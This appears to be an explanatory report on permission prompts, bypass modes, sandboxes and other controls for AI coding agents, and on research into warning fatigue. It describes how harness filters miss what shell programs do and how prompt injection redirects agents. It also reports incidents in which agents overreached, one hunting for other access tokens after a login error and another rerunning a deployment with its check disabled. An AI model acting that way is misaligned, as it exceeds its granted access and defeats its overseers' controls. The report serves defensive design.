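# Permission prompts, bypass flags and enforced limits in AI agents: what the evidence shows

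## How agents are given permission to act, and what makes a control a security boundary

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a shell, a file editor or a web service. The most common kind is the coding agent. A programmer types a request, such as fixing a failing test, and the agent reads files, changes them and runs commands until it finishes or the programmer stops it. Because the agent works on real files and accounts, it can also delete the wrong folder, publish a password or change a system that other people depend on. Developers therefore use two kinds of control. One kind slows an action down or asks a person to confirm it. The other limits in advance what an action can reach, whether or not anyone is watching. The evidence on how much harm each kind prevents comes partly from agents and partly from older software and medicine, where designers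 had long faced the same choice between warning people and stopping them.

### From a request to a running command

A language model on its own only produces text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most coding agents, the model receives a list of tools and outputs a structured request to use one, called a tool call. A separate program, the harness, executes the call, shows the user the result and returns it to the model, which then makes the next call. One session can include hundreds of these rounds. The harness also applies the permission settings. Before executing a call, it can refuse or prompt the user for approval.

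Harnesses offer two kinds of tool for working with files. The built-in tools read, write and search files, and because the harness carries out these operations itself, it can check a file against a list before touching it. The shell tool passes a line of text to the computer's command interpreter, which starts whatever program the line names. The harness handles the text that goes in and the output that comes back, but it cannot monitor what the program does in between, including through other programs it may start. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, warns that these are two paths to the same files and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

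The operating system determines what a running program can access, and on an ordinary laptop that is roughly everything the user can access. Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, points out that separate user accounts keep people's programs apart, but nearly everyone does all their work under one account. Desktop systems offer that person no good way to grant access to everything except the password manager, the bank account and the file of cloud credentials. So when a user approves one shell command, any code it sets off runs with all of that user's permissions.

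### The controls

The most familiar control is the permission prompt, a request for a person to allow or deny one action while the agent works. Claude Code's prompt for a shell command shows a short description, the command and a few possible answers. One answer allows the command, and another also creates an allow rule, a stored setting that lets commands of the same form run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule saved this way for a shell command applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository, the version-controlled folder that contains a project. Users can also write deny rules, which block matching actions and take precedence over allow rules.

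Bypass mode is a setting or start-up flag that turns off all permission prompts, with a handful of exceptions in Claude Code. Anthropic advises using it only inside containers or virtual machines where the agent cannot cause damage.

A rules file is a text file in the repository containing instructions that the agent reads but that nothing enforces. In Claude Code, it is called CLAUDE.md. A team might use it to tell the agent never to open anyone's keys. An automated reviewer is a model that allows or blocks each agent action in place of the user, based on its own judgement of what the user asked for.

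The remaining controls don't rely on a person or model that could be persuaded to allow an action. In a sandbox, the operating system or a virtual machine limits which files and networks a process can reach. A scoped credential is a key or token that gives access only to what one job needs, such as a single repository, whereas the user's own key would give access to all of them. Server-side authorization is a check that an online service runs on its own machines when it receives a request. For example, a code host that blocks direct changes to a protected branch will block them regardless of the settings on the user's laptop. Anthropic notes that this branch protection still applies when its automated reviewer has allowed a push. A gate is a filter between the agent and a service that blocks and logs forbidden requests without using a model.

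### Friction controls and security boundaries

Prompts, warnings and opt-in flags are friction controls. A friction control makes an action slower, more visible or more awkward, but a person can get past it by clicking, typing or changing a setting. A security boundary is a mechanism outside the agent's reach that checks every access of a given kind and blocks what policy forbids, even when nobody is watching. Lecture slides from UT Austin frame the distinction as two questions about any permission system, which are what the agent can touch and when it must ask.

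Saltzer and Schroeder drew much the same distinction in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They used the word "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they gain access. They claimed little more for prescripts than that they discourage abuse by creating an opportunity for human judgment. Elsewhere, they don't count a mechanism as protection if its users can deliberately bypass it. They write that such mechanisms are very good at preventing mistakes but of little value against a systematic attack.

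"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" calls for complete mediation, which means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." The requirement covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. The paper also advises suspicion of any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. This concern applies to allow rules, which are remembered results.

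The reference monitor is an older and more detailed idea related to complete mediation. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes it in an expert panel's report on what the US Air Force would need to let people with different security clearances share one computer. The panel assumed the worst case, a malicious user who already has a legitimate account and may run any program. A reference monitor checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do, and it must meet three requirements.

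1. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worth nothing.
2. The system must always invoke it. If the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

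Anderson checked a Honeywell machine of the day against the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, which violated the second requirement. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to meet the third.

The same requirements can be applied to agents. A rules file checks nothing. A harness's filter on shell commands runs before each command, but it checks only the command's text, not the file accesses that follow. Zhong and colleagues found that some harnesses ship more than a hundred default filter rules in several thousand lines of code, which makes the third requirement hard to meet as well. An automated reviewer fails that requirement, since nobody can test a large model on every input. Tampering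 is also a concern, because permission settings are often stored in files on the disk where the agent works. Claude Code treats its own settings folder as a protected path, but bypass mode skips the prompt for writes there.

A sandbox comes closest to the standard set by Anderson's panel, because the operating system's kernel handles every request a process makes to open a file. But no mainstream kernel is small enough to meet that standard fully. In practice, a security boundary is a separation that its maker has promised to repair when somebody breaks it, which is a weaker assurance than a proof.

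In its published policy for Windows, Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. The boundaries it lists include those between ordinary programs and the kernel, and between one process, user or virtual machine and another. Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance for a reported flaw if the flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough.

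A second list names components that people commonly mistake for boundaries, and Microsoft counts nothing as a boundary unless it has named it as one. The step from administrator to kernel is on this second list because an administrator can switch security features off. A third group holds "defense-in-depth" features, which help against a threat but have limits by design. By default, Microsoft does not issue security updates for ways around these features. The group includes User Account Control, the Windows dialog that asks an administrator to consent to a system-wide change. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* explains that the consent prompt is not a boundary, so getting past it is not a vulnerability.

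Agent controls can be tested the same way, by asking whether the vendor would treat a way around the control as a bug to fix. Anthropic says that a deny rule on a shell command covers the form the agent usually produces but "isn't a security boundary around the program". It refers users to the sandbox for limits that hold however the command is worded. Microsoft's list includes the boundary between users, which keeps other people out of a user's files. An agent normally runs under the user's own account, so it is already inside that boundary.

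### Three dangers

A control has to be judged against specific kinds of agent failure, because different failures need different remedies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes these kinds using cases adapted from the company's internal incident log.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy or a colleague's branch for its own. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user's task called for. One agent hit a login error partway through a job and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, to redirect it. Anthropic lists a fourth possibility, a misaligned model with a goal of its own, which it had not seen in practice when it wrote the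 post.

Friction is most likely to work against honest mistakes, because the agent isn't trying to get around the control and a pause gives somebody the chance to notice the error. Overreach is harder to stop, because the action looks like sensible problem-solving and the agent may treat the control as another problem to solve. In another of Anthropic's cases, a deployment failed its preliminary check and the agent tried again with the check turned off. With prompt injection, an adversary chooses the action and can choose one that looks routine in a permission prompt. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about mechanisms that only prevent accidents applies fully to these attacks.

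### What each control relies on

| Control | What decides at the moment of action | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file | The agent | The agent's cooperation |
| Permission prompt | The user | The user's attention, and enough information to judge |
| Allow rule | A choice the user made earlier | The user's attention on that earlier occasion |
| Bypass mode | Nothing | Safe surroundings |
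| Deny rule | The harness | The action taking a form that the rule matches |
| Automated reviewer | A second model | That model's judgement |
| Sandbox | The operating system or virtual machine | Neither agent nor user, while it stays on |
| Scoped credential | The service that accepts it | Neither, if no broader credential lies within reach |
| Server-side authorization | The service | Neither |
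| Gate | A fixed filter | Neither, if requests have no other route |

Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, divides controls differently, into four layers: instructions, permission rules, the sandbox and operating-system isolation. Soldani calls the first advisory and the other three enforced, and regards confusion between them as the most common cause of lost control. The distinction between the first layer and the rest is right, because the harness applies permission rules and the model cannot override them. But the enforced layers differ in what they control. A permission rule reliably governs the calls that pass through the harness, but does little to limit what a program does after it starts.

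Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and sorted them by who or what enforces the policy: nobody, an outside service, an AI guardrail, ordinary code or the user. They count twelve as deterministic, grouping user decisions with ordinary code. That grouping makes sense if the concern is a language model's unpredictability, but user decisions should not count as deterministic if the concern is an inattentive person. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents and found that users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers they could not see into or control very much.

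### One build command under every control

The command `cargo build` compiles a program written in the Rust language. Most programs use dependencies, packages that other people wrote, and a Rust package can include a build script that runs on the user's machine during compilation. Zhong and colleagues imagine an agent that runs this command on a project with a malicious dependency. The build script silently reads the user's SSH key, a private file that lets its holder log in to servers as that user, and changes the user's shell configuration. Suppose it also tries to send the key to a stranger.

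The agent did nothing wrong in running the command, because the task needed it. One of the three dangers may have arisen earlier, if the agent confused two similar package names, added the package unasked, or chose it because of text on a poisoned web page. But at the moment of the theft, the agent itself does nothing unusual that anyone could catch.

If the only control is a rules file that forbids reading keys, the build script steals the key during what looks to the user like a normal build. The agent follows the rule and never opens the key file itself, but CLAUDE.md has no effect on the build script.

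A permission prompt shows the user the command `cargo build` and asks whether to proceed. The user wants the build, but can only allow or block the build and the theft together. Reading the prompt more carefully doesn't help, because the command looks harmless and the user would have to inspect the dependencies' source code to learn more.

With an allow rule, the user is not even asked. They may have approved the command weeks ago, when the dependencies were clean, and the rule still applies to today's build. A deny rule on the folder that holds the key stops the built-in reading tool, but Anthropic states that such rules do not extend to programs that open files themselves, as a build script does. In bypass mode the user sees no prompt and nothing stops the script, so this attack has the same result as when a user checks the prompt carefully and approves it. If the user followed the advice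 to run bypass mode only in an isolated machine, there is no key there for the script to steal.

An automated reviewer would most likely allow the build. Anthropic's reviewer works from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and its default policy permits installing the dependencies that a project declares. It considers code that the agent wrote during the session, but the dependency's code came from elsewhere and doesn't appear in those messages or tool calls. The script's actions during the build are not tool calls, so the reviewer never checks them.

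In a sandbox, the outcome depends on the policy. If the policy hides the key's folder, the script cannot read the key, whatever the user or the agent believed about the command. Many policies are looser. According to Alpert, the default policy in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, prevented commands from using the network or writing outside the project folder as of September 2025. Under that policy, the script could still read the key, but it could not send it anywhere or change the shell configuration. The user might see an error in the build output, or nothing unusual.

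If an agent's environment holds only a token scoped to one repository, an attacker who steals the token can reach only that repository. Alpert expects companies to give agents their own credentials, with fewer permissions than the people who start them. The benefit disappears if a malicious build script can also read the user's full key.

Server-side authorization doesn't stop a script from stealing the user's key, but it limits what the thief can do with it. If the thief tries to overwrite a protected branch, the code host rejects the attempt, and the user may first learn of the theft from that rejection. Wherever the user does have rights, the server accepts the stolen key because it is valid. A gate would stop the script from sending the key out only if the sandbox blocked every other route to the network.

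### When the sandbox asks

Sandboxes block some legitimate work. For example, a first `cargo build` usually has to download packages, so it fails in a sandbox without network access. Several harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. The user wants the program built, the error looks like a nuisance, and the prompt still shows only `cargo build`. If the user approves, the build script runs with access to everything the user can reach.

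Commands that finish inside this kind of sandbox keep its full protection. When a command fails and the user is asked whether to run it outside the sandbox, the chance that it runs unrestricted is the chance that the user says yes, just as it would be with an ordinary prompt and no sandbox. Under Anderson's second requirement, anything that can suspend the check becomes part of the security mechanism. Here that is a user in the middle of other work, who is neither tamper-proof nor possible to test exhaustively. Zhong and colleagues add that repeated offers to run commands outside the sandbox push users to turn it off entirely.

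A boundary can allow for a more informative prompt than one about the command. In YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, the agent runs `cargo build` without a prompt. When the script tries to read the SSH key, YoloFS pauses the read until the user answers a prompt showing the file's path and the operation. A user who approves hastily would still give the key away, but they would have to approve a program reading their private key.

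## Why people stop reading repeated prompts: theory and laboratory experiments

A user may read a hundred prompts carefully and then approve one dangerous action in haste. A comparison of prompts with enforced limits should therefore count the dangerous actions each allows over a longer period, such as a year of work.

### Counting the dangerous actions that get through

Suppose a user sees N permission prompts in a year, and a share p of them request something dangerous. The miss rate, m, is the share of dangerous actions that the user lets through. The number of dangerous actions that go ahead is then

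N × p × m

and multiplying it by the average damage per action gives the expected harm for the year.

Suppose a user sees 25,000 prompts a year, about 100 per working day, and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes 25 dangerous prompts a year. Experiments with people approving agent actions have found block rates as far apart as 13.6% and 89%. About 21.6 of the 25 dangerous actions would go through at the lower rate and 2.75 at the higher.

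An average of 2.75 misses may be tolerable if someone can repair the damage, but if one miss is enough to ruin a project, the chance of catching all 25 is more useful to know. With an 89% block rate and independent decisions, that chance is 0.89^25, or about 5%.

A boundary that covers a fraction c of the dangerous actions stops all of those and none of the others, so N × p × (1 − c) get through. With c at 80%, five of the 25 go ahead, however tired the user is. If the harness also prompts for those five, 4.3 get through at the lower block rate and 0.55 at the higher one. On its own, a boundary stops more dangerous actions than prompts do when c is greater than the user's block rate, so it has to cover more than 13.6% of them at the lower rate and more than 89% at the higher one.

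Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's chances against a user, but not against a boundary. If a user blocks 89% of attempts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. A boundary blocks all ten if it covers that kind of action, and otherwise blocks none.

### What an approval rate can show

The approval rate is the share of prompts that users accept, and a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. A perfect reviewer of the 25,000 prompts would refuse 25 and approve the other 24,975, for an approval rate of 99.9%. Someone who approved everything without looking would score 100%, only 0.1 percentage points higher.

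Real users also refuse safe actions, perhaps because the agent chose a clumsy method or they changed their minds. If f is the share of safe actions they refuse, the approval rate is (1 − p)(1 − f) + p × m. When p is 0.001, the approval rate depends almost entirely on f. At the 97% approval rate seen in product telemetry, a user would refuse 750 of the 25,000 prompts, and those 750 could include all 25 dangerous actions or none of them.

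Settling the question requires measuring the miss rate, which is only possible if someone knows which actions were dangerous. A company could label the actions in its logs afterwards, or plant harmless test prompts that look dangerous and count how many its users approve. But planted prompts complicate the measurement because they make apparent danger more common, and people are better at finding common things than rare ones.

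### Rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this with an artificial baggage-screening task, in which people searched images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of images that contain a target.

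For 25,000 images, the formula gives 875 misses in the 50% condition and 75 in the 1% condition. Misses became only about twelve times rarer when targets became fifty times rarer. So a filter that removes most dangerous actions before the user sees them is still worth having, but it helps much less than it would if the miss rate stayed constant.

Speed may be part of the cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that when the answer is nearly always "nothing there", people get quicker at giving it and sometimes answer before they have found the target. Attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and found that people missed the rarer targets mainly because their minds wandered.

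Training doesn't make people immune to the low-prevalence effect, which studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found in radiologists and American airport screeners. Mammography is a useful comparison for permission prompts because the danger is about as rare as it might be in an agent's work. Radiologists find three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened. Each image stays in view until they move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, and a prompt also waits for an answer. The comparison is weaker in another respect, since a baggage screener knows what a knife looks like and has to find it, while a user can see the whole command and has to work out what it will do.

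In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, some of them cyberattacks. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 per person), and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the rate reduced accuracy by roughly the same amount. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox" because people get worse at catching the remaining attacks as automated defences remove more of them. Their lowest attack rate was ten times the rate of 1 dangerous prompt in 1,000, and nobody can safely extend the curve that far.

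Most attempted remedies have worked poorly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. The only one that improved detection of rare targets mixed in bursts of frequent targets and told people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. Rewards help somewhat, although *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence affected performance more than reward did. In breast screening, inserting test cases did not improve detection over double screening, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

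A company could copy the burst method by sending its developers a run of fake dangerous prompts with feedback. The developers would then refuse more safe actions and spend time answering the fake prompts.

### When ignoring a warning makes sense

People may also skip warnings on purpose. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that users who reject security advice are often behaving rationally. Following the advice takes effort every day and only slightly reduces the chance of a loss that most of them will never suffer. Herley calculated that if users spent even one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, that time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. Warnings about website certificates were no more worthwhile, since practically all of them appeared to be false alarms.

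The same calculation applies to a single permission prompt. Suppose reading it carefully takes ten seconds, which costs about 17 cents at $60 an hour, and raises the share of dangerous actions the user blocks from 13.6% to 89%. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, careful reading is worth the time only when the average dangerous action would cost more than about $220. Over a year, the user would spend 69 hours, worth about $4,200, to stop 19 more dangerous actions.

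If the agent is working on a disposable copy of a project, the likely loss is below $220 and the user is right to click through. If it can delete a company's only copy of its customer records, the loss is far higher and Herley's conclusion reverses. Irreversible losses also make averages less useful. Herley compares total effort with total losses across a large population, in which most people lose nothing, but a company that permanently loses its records can't offset that loss with the years in which nothing went wrong.

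Herley's reasoning still applies to some irreversible errors. The user spends the time reading the prompt, but an employer or its customers may bear the loss, so skipping the prompt can be rational for the user and bad for others. Reading also doesn't help when the prompt leaves out what matters, as in the `cargo build` example. The ten seconds are then wasted however large the possible loss.

These figures support asking less often. If a harness prompted for only 250 actions a year and those included all 25 dangerous ones, careful reading would be worthwhile once the average loss from a dangerous action reached about $2.20. One prompt in ten would then involve a dangerous action, and research on rare targets suggests that users would miss a smaller share of them. However, the harness would first have to sort the actions reliably, which is hard.

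### What repetition does to attention

Habituation is the decline in attention to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. A habituated person hasn't decided to ignore the signal, unlike the user in Herley's argument. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues studied habituation using functional MRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning and kept falling with further exposures. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted this result in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

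Anderson and colleagues also tested a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance. People habituated to it more slowly than to a conventional warning, as measured by brain scans and, in a separate experiment, by mouse movements.

To test whether attention recovers overnight, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people's brains and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. Each day's 260 images included 20 fixed warnings, each shown four times, and 20 warnings that appeared in four different versions. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Within a day, each repeat of a fixed warning drew about 0.31 fewer fixations than the one before, compared with 0.20 fewer for a changing warning. Attention partly recovered overnight, but the average still fell from 9.1 fixations on the first day to 7.35 on the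 fifth.

The people in the scanner only rated how serious each warning was, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people obey warnings. For 15 weekdays, 102 students used their own Android phones to install and rank three apps a day from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on that list.

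Students in both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design rejected 55%, while those who saw changing designs rejected 76%. The miss rate in the formula therefore rose from 13% to 45% with the fixed design and to 24% with the changing one. Changing the design slowed the decline but did not stop it. The advantage remained when the experiment ended on the fifteenth day, and the researchers did not follow the students after that.

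More than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission, so the decline cannot be due to risky permissions being rare. Students may have learned that the warnings were false alarms, because installing risky apps had no bad consequences. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups. This supports habituation as the reason for the gap between the groups, but false alarms could still account for some of the decline in each.

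The evidence for warnings that change also comes largely from one group of researchers. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), an overlapping team, reported in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that their advantage lasted through a five-day experiment. The team concluded that single-session studies are valid substitutes for longer ones.

Habituation to one message can carry over to another. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) paid 600 online workers to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, the workers had to dismiss a notice about their score. Each worker also saw one security message, either after the first picture and before any notices, or after 14 notices. For some workers, this was a browser's request for their location, which looked much like the score notice. About 25% accepted the request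 when it came before any notices, and about 46% did when it came after 14.

The same experiment showed no significant increase in acceptance for two messages that looked different from the notice, a file download and a spreadsheet containing macros. But each group had only about 60 people, and the statistical range for the download runs from about a seventh of the original odds of acceptance to seven times those odds, so the carry-over could be as large as the one for the location request. Tiredness is a less likely explanation for the main result, because workers who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message reacted about as quickly later as they had early on.

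Many harnesses use the same box for every permission prompt. If habituation carries over in the same way, each approval of a routine test run could make the user less likely to read a request to delete a branch.

### Making people look at the right line

Designers can also disable the approval button until the user interacts with the one line that matters. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested several such designs on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the first experiment, the workers thought they were reviewing online games. On the third game site, 2,277 of them saw a convincing imitation of a Windows dialog that asked to install a plug-in. The dialog named the publisher as Microsoft for some workers and as "Miicr0s0ft" for others.

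With an ordinary dialog, 63% of workers installed the software when the publisher was "Microsoft" and 61% did when it was the fake "Miicr0s0ft". Requiring workers to type the publisher's name before installing nearly halved the dangerous installations, to 32%, but barely changed the safe ones, at 60%.

But 31 people in the typing group still installed the suspicious software, and 23 of them later picked the false name out of a list, so they had noticed it and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Attention is also only part of the problem with agents' permission prompts, since a user can copy out a shell command letter by letter without knowing what it does.

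A plain delay was less useful because it put people off harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. In a second experiment, participants saw a dialog for granting permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer. With an ordinary dialog, 57% granted the harmless request and 51% the dangerous one. With an animated highlight and a ten-second wait, the figures were 24% and 19%, though these are rough because each delayed group had fewer than 40 people.

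In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested what happens after many repetitions. The 872 workers who finished it answered as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. At first they could only click "yes", and a status line counted the dialogs they had answered. After 150 seconds, or after 22 dialogs in some groups, the status line told them to click "no" to finish early. With a plain dialog, 14% obeyed the first time the new message appeared. Bright colours on the status line made little difference. Designs that delayed the "yes" button until an animation finished, or until the person acted on the status line, raised that share to between 44% and 74%.

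All the groups in that experiment saw many dialogs, so it could not measure how much repetition had reduced attention. A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), added groups that saw only a few. With a plain dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell by a factor of three as repetitions increased. The share did not fall with the two devices that made people interact with the line itself, one by typing and the other by swiping the mouse pointer across the text.

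Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, reran part of the follow-up with the original software and 570 new workers. These are the shares who responded to the change at once:

| Dialogs answered before the change | Plain dialog, 2014 | Plain dialog, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

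Swiping did better than the plain dialog at every level of repetition in both studies. In the replication, the share of people who responded to the swipe dialog fell by 18 percentage points between 1 dialog and 20, although repetition had seemed to have no effect on it in the original study. Each test took place within minutes, so the studies show only very short-term gains.

Swiping also takes extra time, even with practice. The median worker in the 2013 experiment took 37 seconds over the first swipe dialog and less than five after practice, but swiping still added three or four seconds each time. At 25,000 prompts a year, that adds up to 21 to 28 hours. Forced delays did not improve detection in Wolfe's search tasks, so the extra time probably helps only when the prompt directs the reader to a particular piece of text.

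### From paid volunteers to people using agents

Laboratory participants have little to lose, so Busse and colleagues put money at stake in their main experiment, with 1,236 workers. Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correctly accepted message, up to 50 cents, and lost everything they had earned so far if they accepted a message from an unknown sender. Compared with no bonus, the smaller payment reduced the share of wrong acceptances by 12 percentage points and the larger one by 14. Twenty practice dialogs instead of one raised that share by 16 points, but swiping cancelled almost all of the increase.

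If 50 cents makes that much difference, experiments with nothing at stake may exaggerate how careless people are when their own files are at risk. Bravo-Lillo's dissertation, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, also notes that people are more willing to take risks in a laboratory than in daily life. But the repetition studies may understate carelessness in another way, because answering dialogs was the participants' whole job, whereas someone using a coding agent is thinking about the program and sees each prompt as an interruption. These experiments can't show which bias is larger.

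The participants also knew less about programming than a typical agent user. Only 23% of the workers in the Microsoft experiment said they had any knowledge of it. A professional developer can more easily recognise a destructive command, but may also be more confident about skipping the prompt. The evidence from radiologists and airport screeners gives some reason to doubt that expertise keeps people attentive, although their work did not involve reading shell commands.

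The experiments differ even more from agent use in the number of prompts. The students in the app-store experiment saw fewer than five warnings a day, or about 71 each over three weeks. With the fixed design, that was enough to lower the rejection rate for risky apps from 87% to 55%. A developer who gets 100 prompts a day passes 71 before the end of the first day, without the overnight breaks the students had. The miss rate might climb much faster as a result, or it might level off early. The students' results don't show which, and participants in the five-day brain-scan study, who saw 260 images a day, didn't have to approve or refuse anything.

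## Where warnings were strengthened or replaced by blocks in earlier software and in medicine

Browser makers, Microsoft and hospitals have all changed warnings that were already in daily use, and several recorded what happened afterwards. Some changes made a warning more persuasive or harder to dismiss, and others removed the user's choice.

### Browser warnings in daily use

A browser shows a full-page warning when it suspects a page is dangerous. Malware and phishing warnings come from Google's list of harmful sites, which is almost never wrong. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the right site. An attacker on the network or a badly configured server can cause this, and the browser usually can't tell which.

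In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied about 25.4 million of these warnings, using data that Chrome and Firefox users had agreed to share. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to reach the page.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Earlier laboratory studies had recorded click-through rates of 55% to 80% for a very similar Firefox SSL warning. In one of them, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. The lower field rate suggests that laboratory studies overstated how often people click through this warning, although Firefox had also changed the wording in the meantime.

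Within each browser, users dismissed SSL warnings at least three times as often as the more accurate malware and phishing warnings. Many of those dismissals may have been reasonable, since earlier research had found that configuration errors triggered false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites.

The 37-point gap between the two browsers' SSL warnings is harder to explain. Firefox users had to click three times to proceed and Chrome users only once, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that this was the reason, because Chrome users clicked through malware warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so it didn't repeat the warning for a site the user had already accepted. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox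 and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, where they might have been more likely to turn back. Leaving those sites out of the count could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. The Firefox figure is also less certain because it comes from only 10,976 warnings shown to users of pre-release versions.

Chrome users dismissed warnings for the most common SSL error 81.8% of the time and warnings for a rarer one, an expired certificate, 57.4% of the time. They also dismissed the common warning faster. Akhawe and Felt interpreted this as a sign of warning fatigue. But an expired certificate often appears on a site that worked the day before, so surprise could also explain why users dismissed that warning less often.

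Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt assume to be more technical on average, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warning, so the results don't show that experts are generally more careless. But they also give no reason to expect programmers to read permission prompts more carefully than other people.

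When a trusted news site loaded an advertisement from a listed domain, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, whereas Firefox silently blocked the advertisement and showed the rest. Akhawe and Felt believe this helps to explain why Chrome's malware click-through rate varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week while Firefox's barely changed. Chrome users who trusted the site may not have believed the warning, whereas Firefox users got the page they wanted without having to make a decision.

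### A more persuasive warning that people still misunderstood

In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to help people understand it (comprehension) and, failing that, to get them to turn back (adherence). The adherence rate is the share of warnings that users obey, the opposite of the click-through rate.

The redesigned warning replaced technical terms such as "certificate" with short sentences about attackers stealing passwords, messages or credit card details. The new layout favoured the safe choice, which became a bright blue button. The link for continuing became plain grey text that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced".

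To test comprehension, Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 survey responses to the new text and to the text of four existing warnings. They asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked a hacker reading the email or malware infecting the computer. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, compared with 37.7% with Chrome's old text. Guessing would have produced about 50%. Asked what a hacker might see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website, only 18% picked bank statements with either text. Most thought that everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

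The adherence test was a randomised experiment on users of pre-release versions of Chrome in the summer of 2014, with more than 4,000 warnings in each group.

| Text | Layout | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording made almost no difference by itself, so nearly all of the improvement came from the layout. Google then released the grey version to everyone, and adherence among ordinary users who shared their data rose from 37% to 62%. Adherence was still 61% several months later, which makes novelty an unlikely explanation. But most users saw no more than one SSL warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to the new design.

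Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so they don't know whether people got better at avoiding danger. Some users may have missed the hidden link or switched to another browser. The layout steered people towards turning back, which is nearly always acceptable on the web because it usually does little harm. A permission prompt has no choice that is right so often. If a harness made "deny" the bright blue button, users who followed the colour would refuse hundreds of safe actions for every dangerous one.

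### Certificate errors with no way through

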